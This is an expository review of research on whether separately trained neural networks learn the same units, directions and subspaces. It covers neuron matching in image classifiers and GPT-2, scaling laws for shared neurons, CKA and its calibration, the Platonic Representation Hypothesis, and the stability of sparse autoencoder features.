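A unit's position in its layer doesn't indicate what it tracks. If two units in a hidden layer swap places along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer adds up the same contributions in a different order, so the network's output stays the same for every input. This property is called permutation symmetry. A layer of 500 units has 500! equivalent orderings, and random starting weights make them all equally likely. If unit 17 responds to curves in one run, a curve unit in another run could be at any of the 500 positions.

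Researchers therefore match units by their activations, usually with the Pearson correlation. It ignores scale, which is useful because a unit with smaller activations can have the same effect through larger readout weights. Suppose networks A and B each have three units, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

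The best-correlation rule matches each unit in A to the unit in B it correlates with most. Here, A1 and A2 are both matched to B1, and A3 is matched to B2. The result depends on the direction, since matching from B to A pairs B1 and B2 with A1, and B3 with A3.

A one-to-one assignment uses every unit exactly once and maximises the total correlation. Pairing A1 with B1 leaves only weakly correlated pairs among the other units, for a total of 1.3. The best assignment instead matches A1 with B2, A2 with B1, and A3 with B3, for a total of 1.85.

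The rule of mutual nearest neighbours keeps a pair only if each unit is the other's best match, so only A1 and B1 qualify. A2 is left unmatched despite its correlation of 0.85, because B1 is closer to A1.

Two units can be mutual nearest neighbours without being similar. The largest correlation in any table always forms a mutual pair, even if it is only 0.05, so any two networks will have at least one match. Many more matches could arise by chance. In an N × N table of independent random numbers, each entry has a 1 in 2N − 1 chance of being the largest in both its row and its column, so about N/2 entries would count as matches. Real correlations are not independent, so researchers have to measure the chance level for the networks they compare.

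### Some units recur in image classifiers

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four networks based on AlexNet on ImageNet, each from different random starting weights. The networks reached accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. In the convolutional layers, Li and colleagues treated each channel (one detector applied at every position in the image) as a unit, and computed correlations between channels across all validation images and positions.

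Many units in the first layer of one network had nearly perfect counterparts in another, while the worst-matched had a best correlation of about 0.3. Matches became rarer in the later layers:

| Convolutional layer | Units | Share with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

Matching units by mutual information, which also detects nonlinear dependence, gave similar results to matching them by correlation. Seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer were the same under both measures.

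For well-matched units, the best-correlation rule and the one-to-one assignment usually chose the same partner. Where they disagreed, the assigned partner was often much less correlated with the unit. Li and colleagues suggest that two networks may have different numbers of units for the same subject. If one network has six units for human faces and the other has five, a one-to-one assignment has to pair the sixth with an almost unrelated unit.

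A unit with no single counterpart in another network may still correspond to a small group of units there. To test this, researchers predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the first two layers, a few units predicted almost as well as the whole layer. One version used an average of 4.7 units per prediction in the first layer, and another used 2.5 in the second. Some units without a counterpart therefore correspond to a small group. In layers three to five, predictions were poor even without the penalty. The networks may differ there, or the fitting procedure may have failed to find a good mapping.

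### Groups of units

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, replaced this search with an exact definition. A group of units in one network matches a group in another if a weighted sum of the units in either group can reproduce each unit in the other, with an error of at most a fraction ε of that unit's activation. The definition uses weighted sums because they are all the next layer receives, so it could get the same information from either group.

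The union of two matches is also a match, so every pair of layers has a single largest one. An algorithm finds it by starting with all the units in both layers, deleting any that the remaining units in the other layer cannot reproduce, and repeating until nothing changes. Wang and colleagues also looked for simple matches, which do not break down into smaller ones. If two networks had learned the same units, most simple matches would contain one unit from each.

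Researchers trained five networks for each of several architectures, on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. In most convolutional layers the largest match contained few units, and in deep networks almost none. Layers near the input were more similar, and so were layers near the output of accurate networks, which is unsurprising because their outputs have to agree. Even there, small simple matches were very rare. In one layer near the output, the simple matches contained about 85 to 110 units.

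Much of the apparent contradiction with the earlier study comes from the stricter standard. For a pair of single units, an error of at most 0.3 requires a cosine of at least 0.95 between their activations, while Li and colleagues looked for correlations above 0.5. Deletions can also cascade, because when the algorithm removes one unit, units in the other network that depended on it may fail the test too. The result is good evidence that separate runs rarely produce interchangeable units or small groups of units. It does not rule out units that respond to the same feature with different errors, and Wang and colleagues ask whether their measure is the right one.

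### Universal units in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found a similar result in language models, using a better baseline. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, they compared five GPT-2 models of the same size trained from different seeds. They measured activations in the feed-forward layers, which alternate with the attention layers in a transformer, on 100 million tokens. For each unit in one model, they found the highest correlation with any unit in each of the other four.

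They then repeated the search after multiplying the activations of each layer in the other models by a random matrix, which approximately rotates them. If the units' axes were no more special than other directions, the rotated layers would match equally well. The excess correlation is the best ordinary correlation minus the best rotated one, averaged over the four models.

Gurnee and colleagues called a unit universal if its excess correlation exceeded 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 units met this threshold. That share, about 1.3%, was roughly the same in Pythia-160M, a model from another family, but it was 4.16% in GPT-2 small. The researchers suggested that larger models might have a lower share, but Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small have the same number of units, so size alone can't explain why their shares differ.

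A unit with a good match in one model usually had a good match in all of them. The gap between a unit's best correlation in the model that matched it most closely and in the one that matched it least closely averaged only 0.049, or 0.105 for universal units. Most units also had their closest match at a similar depth.

Universal units were usually silent and occasionally very active, as one would expect of monosemantic units. Their weights were large, which is costly under weight decay and so suggests that they are useful. The activations of other units, measured before the nonlinearity, roughly followed a bell curve. Many universal units had a clear interpretation:

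- Some responded to a single word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, there was a universal unit that responded most to that letter and less strongly to tokens that begin with it.
- Some responded to the previous token, for instance if it contained a comma, or to the position in the text.
- Others responded to grammatical forms, medical text or places in Canada.

Many universal units had near duplicates in the same model, so the number of universal units differs from the number of shared features. GPT-2 medium, for example, had 105 units for the token that marks the beginning of a text. The best-correlation rule counts all the duplicates, while mutual nearest neighbours would leave out some, like A2 in the example above. Few of the duplicates had nearly identical weights. The duplicates may respond alike to a common feature but differ on rarer ones, or their errors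 may differ and partly cancel when the next layer adds their outputs.

### When universal units appear and what removing them does

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 small models through training, using 5 million tokens. They compared one model with each of the others separately instead of averaging the excess over all four. The share of universal units changed much more with the threshold than with training:

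| Training steps | Excess above 0.4 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

At the threshold of 0.5, the share of universal units after 100,000 steps, a quarter of the full training, was 83% of its value after 300,000 steps, so most universal units must form by then. More than 80% of the units that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. This figure exceeded 90% in the last two layers and was lowest in the early middle layers.

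Nandan and colleagues then set the universal units' output to zero. This changed the models' predictions substantially, especially when the units were in the first layer, while removing non-universal units had little effect. The comparison is hard to interpret because it is unclear how many non-universal units were removed. The paper refers to "control" units in one place and to all non-universal units in another. The latter would be about 94% of the feed-forward units, and it would be very surprising if removing that many had little effect.

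A later experiment by Dravid, Bahri and colleagues used a better control. They silenced 2,672 units in Pythia-160M that had matches in a GPT-2 model, out of 36,864 units in total. For comparison, they silenced five random samples of unmatched units, each the same size and distributed the same way across the layers. Removing the matched units did much more damage to the model's predictions. This is good evidence that matched units matter more on average, but part of the difference may reflect the matched units' larger weights, because the control units were not chosen to have equally strong output.

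### Rosetta neurons and model size

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) measured how the number of recurring units changes with model size. It uses the term "Rosetta neurons" for units that are mutual nearest neighbours in two independently trained models. Most of its comparisons are between model families, which differ in architecture and often in training data as well as in seed.

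Dravid and colleagues paired language models of similar size from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and ran both models in each pair on about 10 million tokens. The models had between about 100 million and 30 billion parameters, and 40,000 to 2 million units. Because different families divide text into different tokens, they averaged each unit's activations over stretches of text that started and ended at token boundaries in both models. For images, they paired models that generate pictures with models trained to represent them, and used 50,000 generated pictures. These models had up to 5 billion parameters.

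In both cases the number of matches followed a power law:

number of matches = c × (number of units)^α,

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. At α = 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has 10^0.6, or about four times, as many matches. Their share of all units falls to 4/10, or 40%, of its former value. With 100 times as many units, there are about 16 times as many matches and the share falls to 16%. The number of recurring units therefore grows while they become a smaller minority.

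The curves fit closely, with R² values around 0.99, but each was fitted to only three to six model sizes, so the exponents are less certain than those values suggest. Loosening the rule that kept only the single nearest neighbour gave more matches but similar exponents.

Two baselines show that chance matches don't explain the growth. Untrained networks of the same sizes had few matches, and the number did not rise steadily with size. For the second baseline, Dravid and colleagues used trained networks but shuffled one model's inputs relative to the other's before computing the correlations. Each unit kept its usual range of activations, but two units could no longer match by responding to the same text or image. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained at any size. If the correlations were independent random numbers, about half of the units would match. The actual count was far lower, probably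 because many units in one model share the same nearest neighbour in the other.

A smaller experiment isolates the effect of size more cleanly, because it compares pairs of Pythia models that differ only in their seeds. All the models saw the same amount of text:

| Parameters | Units | Matches before training | Matches after 1,000 steps | Matches at the end | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
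| 14 million | 3,072 | 51 | 254 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 101 | 630 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 143 | 417 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 97 | 5,192 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 106 | 9,770 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The exponent at the end of training was 0.68, which supports the suggestion by Gurnee and colleagues that the share falls with size, at least within one family. The two largest models had far more matches after 1,000 steps than at the end, possibly because all runs learn the strongest patterns first, so their units are most alike before the runs begin to learn rarer ones.

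The table also shows how much the reported share depends on the matching rule. For Pythia-160M, counting mutual nearest neighbours gives 8.6%, while requiring an excess correlation above 0.5 gives about 1.3%. Changing the model family made less difference. Pythia-160M had 3,156 matches with another Pythia-160M trained from a different seed and 2,672, about 15% fewer, with a GPT-2 model of similar size.

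### Recurring units become more selective

Matched units also became more selective as models grew. In the language models, Dravid and colleagues compared each unit's output weights with the directions for all the tokens the model can predict. They measured selectivity by the kurtosis of the results, which is high when a unit strongly affects only a few tokens. Average kurtosis rose with model size for matched units and stayed near zero for the others.

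For images, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 pictures that most activated a unit and asked whether one visual feature explained them all. As models grew, it answered yes more often for matched units and less often for unmatched ones. In a separate test of this method, GPT-5.4 was 79% accurate at predicting which new pictures would activate a unit, compared with 50% for guessing, so its judgements are informative but far from perfect.

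Some difference between the two groups is expected, because a unit that responds to one common feature is easier to match across runs than one that responds to an idiosyncratic mixture of features. The gap also widened with size, which is more interesting.

Larger Pythia models also had more matched units for specialised material such as code and mathematics. One matched unit in a 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to JavaScript. Dravid and colleagues chose it using ordinary text data, then used its activation to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages. It scored 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. An unmatched unit that also seemed to respond to JavaScript scored 0.09, and random selection scored 0.06. The comparison covers only one unit of each kind.

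### A model of limited capacity

Dravid and colleagues explain the power law by assuming that a model has more useful features than units, so it must represent some of them in superposition. They assume that the importance of the r-th most important feature is proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1. Each feature has an isolation score s, which is the variance it contributes to its most dedicated unit divided by the variance from everything else in that unit.

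The network is supposed to choose the scores that maximise

sum over features of importance × log(1 + s),

while the scores add up to at most a constant times the number of units N. The logarithm means that making a mixed unit purer is worth more than improving an already pure one. At the best solution, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that receives any, so importance/(1 + s) is constant. This gives

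s = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features ranked above a cutoff r₀, and zero for the rest. The total budget then makes r₀ grow in proportion to N^(1/β). For example, with β = 2 and a budget equal to the number of units:

| | 9,801 units | 39,601 units |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff rank r₀ | 100 | 200 |
| Isolation of feature 10 | 99 | 399 |
| Isolation of feature 50 | 3 | 15 |
| Features with isolation of at least 3 | 50 | 100 |

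Quadrupling the number of units only doubles the number of well-isolated features, but it makes the features that were already isolated much purer. The model therefore explains both the slow growth in matches and the rise in selectivity.

If a feature has the same isolation s in two runs, and the rest of the activity in the two units that track it is unrelated, the correlation between those units is s/(1 + s). An isolation of 3 gives a correlation of 0.75, and an isolation of 1 gives 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 can mean that the shared feature accounts for only half of each unit's variance.

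The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Nobody has measured β separately, so the model can fit any exponent below 1 with a suitable value of β. Simulations reproduced the predicted growth, but they took the isolation scores from the theory, so they tested the matching procedure and not whether training produces those scores. The model also gives each well-isolated feature one unit of its own, which does not fit the near duplicates in GPT-2. And it does not explain why gradient descent would solve this particular allocation problem.

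Unlike its predecessor DINOv2, the image model DINOv3 is an exception to the pattern, because its number of matches did not rise steadily with size. DINOv3 is trained with a constraint that keeps some internal statistics close to those from earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suspect that this constraint changes how features are arranged across units, so the growth law may depend on the training method.

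### Starting weights and data order

A new seed usually changes both the starting weights and the order of the training examples. To separate their effects, researchers hold one fixed and vary the other. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) tested every combination of a set of starting weights and a set of data orders. The two contributed about equally to the spread in performance; on one task, the standard deviations they produced were 0.058 and 0.059. However, only the final classification layer had random starting weights, so the result is weak evidence about how hidden units form.

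In experiments that train whole networks, the two effects do not simply add up. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), varying any one source of randomness alone gave about the same spread in accuracy as varying all of them. For image classifiers trained for 64 passes through the data, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.158% when only the starting weights varied and 0.160% when everything random did. In short training runs, slightly changing a single starting weight was enough to make two networks disagree on about 7% of their predictions. Training seems to amplify small differences, so it makes little sense to assign each source a percentage of the variation.

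*The FID Lottery* (2026) found a similar interaction in image generators. Varying only the starting weights reproduced about 67% of the standard deviation in a quality score, and varying only the noise added during training reproduced about 77%. As shares of the variance, these are 45% and 59%, which add up to slightly more than 100% even before data order is counted. The same starting weights could be among the best with one combination of data order and noise and among the worst with another.

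Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, reached the same conclusion with small transformers that learned geometric relations between cities. Across 278 seeds, the final training losses differed by at most 5%, but accuracy on a new kind of question after fine-tuning ranged from 7% to 50%. They then combined the starting weights of ten runs with the data orders of the same ten runs. A run's original accuracy did not predict how well its starting weights would do with other data orders, or its data order with other starting weights, so a good outcome depended on the combination of the two.

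Other comparisons find that the two sources matter about equally, or that data order matters slightly more. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that they had similar effects on accuracy outside the training distribution and none on accuracy within it. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used versions of Pythia-160M that differ in only one of the two. The kinds of text that contributed most to learning at each stage were much the same across versions, though data order may have caused somewhat more variation.

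Data order can determine which feature a network learns. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, trained networks on arithmetic modulo 9,973 with the examples in a fixed, structured order. That order determined the main frequency in the learned representation, which was the same for all the starting weights tested. In the modular addition network of He and colleagues, the starting weights instead determined which frequency each unit carried. LeDoux's result comes from an artificial task, and ordinary training shuffles the examples, which removes most regularities in their order.

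These studies measured performance, the influence of data or whole representations, so they do not show which source of randomness changes single units more. The one-factor versions of Pythia-160M would allow a direct test. They belong to a collection that *PolyPythias* (2025) extended to ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Researchers could match units between runs that share only their starting weights, and between runs that share only their data order. When two runs share starting weights, unit 17 starts identical in both networks, so its position is informative. If its best match after training is usually unit 17, the starting weights have largely determined which unit tracks which feature.

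### What an unmatched unit might be

Most units in these language models have no match in another run. Some are unmatched only because of the matching rule. A near duplicate may go unmatched because another unit correlates slightly better with the same partner, and a correlation of 0.49 would fall just short of a threshold of 0.5. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the threshold, so a useful report gives the share of matched units at several thresholds, along with a baseline.

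An unmatched unit could also be noise, meaning its response is left over from the random starting weights and does nothing useful. If so, silencing it should make no difference. But the lack of a difference is weak evidence of noise, because other units may carry the same information. It is also unlikely that more than 90% of the units in a large language model are useless.

Many unmatched units are probably mixtures of features that other runs mix differently. Suppose a unit in one network adds up k independent features of equal variance, and another network has a separate unit for each. The mixed unit's correlation with each separate unit is 1/√k. With two features this is 0.71, so a correlation well above 0.5 does not prove that two units track the same thing. With five it is 0.45, and the mixed unit appears to have no counterpart, although a weighted sum of the five separate units reproduces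 it exactly. Using sparse prediction, Li and colleagues found such small groups in the first two layers of their image classifiers.

The remaining possibility is that the unit tracks a real feature that the other run did not learn. The gain from joining separately trained networks suggests that this happens. In GPT-2, however, probably few features have a clean unit in some runs and none in others. Such a unit would correlate strongly with units in some models and weakly with those in the rest, but the differences Gurnee and colleagues found between models were small. Five runs can't rule out that many features appear in only one run in twenty, because a unit for such a feature would look just like an unmatched mixture. To tell them apart, researchers could try to predict the unit's activation from the whole corresponding layer of the other network. If a weighted sum works on new inputs,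 the other run contains the same information in a different arrangement. If even a more flexible predictor fails at every layer, the first run may be the only one that learned the feature.

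## Whether separate runs share directions and spaces

Two runs can learn the same information but spread it differently over their units. Matching units one by one misses this shared information, so researchers also compare directions, subspaces and whole layers.

### The same information with no unit in common

Suppose one network has two units whose activations equal two independent features, x and y, with equal variance. A second network has one unit that computes (x + y)/√2 and another that computes (y − x)/√2. Its activations are the first network's activations rotated by 45 degrees. An input with x = 3 and y = 1 produces the activations (3, 1) in the first network and about (2.83, −1.41) in the second.

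No unit in the second network tracks x alone or y alone. Every correlation between a unit in one network and a unit in the other is 0.71 or −0.71. Yet a readout can recover x exactly by multiplying the second network's two activations by 0.71 and −0.71 and adding the results. The distance between the activations for any two inputs is also the same in both networks.

In wider layers these correlations are even weaker. After a random rotation of 500 independent units with equal variance, a rotated unit's best correlation with any original unit is typically about 0.14. Someone who counted matched units would conclude that the two layers had nothing in common, although they contain exactly the same information. The problem is most serious in layers without a privileged basis, such as a transformer's residual stream.

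### Degrees of sameness

Two layers can therefore be the same in several senses, listed here roughly from strict to loose:

| Notion | What has to agree | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same units | each unit has a counterpart that responds in the same way | the order of the units |
| Same directions | each feature direction has a counterpart that is equally active on every input | how each direction is spread over the units |
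| Same subspace | weighted sums of either network's directions reproduce the other's | which directions each network uses within the space |
| Same pairwise similarities | any two inputs are equally similar in both layers | a rotation of the whole layer |
| Same nearest neighbours | each input has the same inputs closest to it | the distances themselves |

Matching units imply matching directions, and matching directions imply a shared subspace. Equal pairwise similarities imply the same nearest neighbours. But a shared subspace does not imply equal similarities. Suppose two networks have the same two units, except that the first unit's activations are three times as large in the second network. Each unit correlates perfectly with its counterpart. In the first network, three inputs are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the first input's nearest neighbour is the second. In the second network,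 the same inputs are at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 2), so the first input's nearest neighbour is the third.

Equal similarities do imply a shared subspace, because only a rotation or reflection preserves all of them. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore arrange such criteria in a lattice, or branching order, instead of on a single scale. They argue that several studies of convergence disagree because they use criteria from different parts of this lattice.

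### Centred kernel alignment

The most common score for comparing whole layers is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its linear version starts from the covariance between every unit in layer A and every unit in layer B over the same inputs. Let S(A, B) be the sum of the squares of these covariances, and let S(A, A) and S(B, B) be the same sums within each layer. Then

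CKA = S(A, B) / √(S(A, A) × S(B, B)).

The result lies between 0 and 1. It also equals the cosine between two tables of pairwise similarities, one for each network. The similarity of two inputs is the dot product of their activations after subtracting each unit's mean.

CKA stays the same when the units are reordered, when a layer is rotated or reflected, or when the whole layer is scaled by the same factor. In the example of the 45-degree rotation, with variances of 1, all three sums equal 2, so CKA is 1. CKA does change when a layer is stretched along one direction. If one unit's activations are three times as large in the second network, the sums are 10, 2 and 82, and CKA falls to 0.78, although every unit has a perfect counterpart.

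Two networks can also get a high score despite a large difference. Suppose both layers contain a unit equal to 3x, but the other unit is y in one network and an unrelated feature z in the other. CKA is then 81/82, or about 0.99, even though the networks share only one of their two features. Easy features often account for far more variance than hard ones, so two runs could share the easy features, differ on the hard ones, and still get an excellent score.

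### When agreement appears

In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) compared image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. They tried to map each layer of one network onto the same layer of the other in three ways: reordering the units, rotating the layer, and applying an unrestricted linear map. They scored each map by the correlation between the mapped activations and the other network's actual activations.

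Rotations worked almost as well as arbitrary linear maps, so the layers had nearly the same geometry. Reordering worked less well but still captured a good deal. In ResNet18, its scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.72 across layers. When Kapoor and colleagues applied a random rotation to one network before reordering, the scores fell to between 0.15 and 0.58, so the runs also shared axes to some extent. Vision transformers showed no such drop, probably because the activations tested have no privileged basis.

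Agreement was highest in the early layers and declined with depth. On 17 sets of altered or unusual images, early layers agreed about as well as on ordinary photographs, but later layers agreed less. A claim that two runs share a representation therefore applies to a stated set of inputs, as does a claim that a unit tracks a feature.

Most of the agreement appeared during the first pass through the training images, well before accuracy stopped improving. Language models showed a similar pattern. Among versions of Pythia-160M trained with different seeds, agreement on a set of sentences peaked after about 8 to 10 billion tokens of training text and then levelled off or fell slightly, while the models' predictions kept improving up to 300 billion tokens.

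Kapoor and colleagues conclude that shared input statistics and architecture cause most of the agreement, and that the final solution to the task matters much less. The timing alone is weak evidence for this, because one pass through ImageNet includes more than a million labelled images, and units can turn towards directions that matter for the task before the loss falls much. Better evidence is that networks trained without labels reached most of their agreement equally early. The scores may also not reflect later changes that affect behaviour but involve little variance.

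### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a much broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They proposed that as neural networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks have different architectures, objectives and kinds of data. To test this, they gave photographs to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each pair, they found the photograph's nearest neighbours in the vision model and the caption's nearest neighbours in the language model, then measured how many matched. This overlap tended to be higher for more capable models.

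*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that model size can inflate similarity scores in two ways. The first is through width, because unrelated units have small chance correlations in a finite sample, and CKA adds up their squares over all pairs. For two layers of independent Gaussian noise with d units each, tested on n inputs, the expected CKA is about d/(d + n). With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.2 for 256 units, 0.5 for 1,024 units and 0.8 for 4,096 units. Chance overlap between lists of the ten nearest neighbours is about 1% at every width, because it depends only on the length of the lists and the number of inputs.

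The second is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so the highest score is larger even if the models are unrelated.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that each photograph was paired with the wrong caption, and repeating the whole procedure many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. If t is the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, the calibrated score is

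(observed score − t) / (1 − t),

or zero if the observed score is below t. For example, a small model with a score of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.2 has a calibrated score of 0.375. A large model with a score of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.5 has one of only 0.2, so the correction reverses their order.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' performance ranking from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85, but distances between nearby inputs did not agree after calibration. They therefore propose a narrower version, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models come to agree about which inputs are close to one another but not about how far apart they are.

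This is strong evidence that raw CKA scores from models of different sizes are not comparable. It is weaker evidence that global similarity has stopped growing, because the correction has a side effect that Shi and colleagues describe. The threshold follows the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which need not be the pair with the highest real score. One layer with an unusually high effective dimension can therefore raise the threshold for the whole model. They measured how strongly the highest CKA score rose with language-model size in four families:

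| Family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they chose the layer in advance, halfway through the model or at the end, calibration did not change the sign of the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. Their trends are also fragile, because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, and normalising the activations differently turned the mid-depth BLOOMZ trends from positive to strongly negative for both neighbour overlap and CKA.

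*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that models' agreement on which inputs are related extends beyond local neighbourhoods. The paper connects all the inputs in each model with the shortest possible network of links and counts the links that two models share. This overlap also grew with model size after calibration, but most of it disappeared when the lengths of the links had to agree closely. However, the shortest network always includes a link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found such links made up about 88% of the shared ones. The result therefore adds little evidence of agreement on a larger scale.

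Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of inputs. If the number of neighbours compared stays at ten, adding inputs brings each input's nearest neighbours closer to it, so the test measures similarity at a finer scale. As Shi and colleagues increased the number of images from 256 to 16,384, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. For four pairs of Pythia-410M models that differed only in their seeds, the overlap hardly changed. Separate runs of one model therefore match at a much finer scale than a vision model and a language model do, so the evidence for convergence between runs is stronger than the evidence for the Platonic hypothesis.

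### Untrained networks as a baseline

Shuffling the inputs shows how much similarity to expect between unrelated networks. But two untrained networks that receive the same inputs are already related, because similar inputs tend to produce similar activations in each network.

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured this effect in 14 language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA between two models was 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training. The untrained models also shared more nearest neighbours, 59.2% against 43.5% after training, so width can't account for their high CKA. With five neighbours among 800 problems, chance overlap would be less than 1%. Training therefore made these models less alike, and their shared architecture and inputs could explain much of the similarity that remained.

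The size of the difference is less certain. In other analyses of the same trained models, Usama and Chang found average CKA scores of 0.83 to 0.90 for problems of different difficulty, but only 0.274 for later layers, so the comparison probably depends heavily on which layers the average includes. Kapoor and colleagues found the opposite effect of training in image classifiers. Training raised rotation scores between runs of the same architecture by about 145% in the first half of the network and 494% in the second. The two studies differ in the kind of model, the score, and whether the models shared an architecture, so neither refutes the other. Both comparisons need an untrained baseline, because a score of 0.85 could reflect a large effect of training or none.

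### Sparse autoencoders as lists of directions

Scores for whole layers don't identify the directions that two runs share. Researchers usually look for individual directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which they train on the activations of a network that has already finished training. From a vector of activations h, the SAE computes a long list of strengths,

z = σ(Wₑh + bₑ),

where σ sets most of the entries to zero, and then reconstructs the activations as

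ĥ = W_d z + b_d.

Each column of W_d is a direction in the layer's activation space, and together the columns form the SAE's dictionary. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping most strengths at zero. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest strengths, while other designs penalize the sum of the strengths. A layer with 768 dimensions might have a dictionary of 16,384 directions, with 64 in use on any one token.

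The SAE starts from its own random weights, so its seed is a source of variation separate from the seed of the network under study. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the SAE's seed, keeping the language model, the text and its order the same. They matched the directions in two dictionaries one-to-one, and counted a pair as shared if the reading weights Wₑ and the writing weights W_d both gave that pairing, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each case. This threshold is far above chance, since the best match for a random direction among 32,768 others in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.15. But "shared" directions can still differ considerably, by up to about 45 degrees.

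A single SAE's dictionary leaves out some of a layer's features. Two SAEs with 131,000 directions each for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them, and two with 32,768 each for a layer of the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the directions in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these directions had clear meanings, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its counterpart in another SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to something else.

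On Pythia-160M, the shared fraction fell steadily as Paulo and Belrose enlarged the dictionary. Earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries found that more than 90% was shared, but they also used a sparsity penalty instead of TopK, and the penalty by itself increases agreement.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of basic directions, and prove that under suitable conditions a small dictionary recovers the most common ones and a larger dictionary adds rarer ones. They tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 directions. The experiment varied the dictionary's size and not its seed, but it suggests that small dictionaries from different seeds would agree because they contain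 mostly common features, for which every SAE has plenty of training examples.

### Unstable directions in shared subspaces

If a direction doesn't reappear in a second SAE, that SAE may have missed that part of the activation space or described it with other directions. To find out which, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 directions and differing only in their starting weights. For each direction, the researchers counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

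About 52% of the directions were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Descriptions of unstable directions often referred to word fragments, while descriptions of stable ones more often referred to phrases and grammatical roles. Unstable directions also mattered less. Removing a set of them changed the reconstruction and the model's predictions only slightly, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to make up for their lower activity.

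The unstable directions in one dictionary nevertheless occupied nearly the same subspace as those in another. For any number of dimensions, the subspace that best fit one seed's unstable directions accounted for almost as much of another seed's as a subspace of the same size fitted to that other seed. The unstable directions had an effective dimension of about 60% to 65% of the layer's, compared with 80% for stable directions. This is more than 450 dimensions, so the shared subspace is still large.

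Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen using artificial data. They generated activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions, of which 80 were spread throughout the space and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds found the 80 almost perfectly. The 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs recovered the region they occupied. In a plane, many different sets of directions can produce the same sums, so finding the original ones does little to reduce the reconstruction error. The experiment shows that this mechanism is enough to make directions unstable, but not that it causes every unstable direction in GPT-2.

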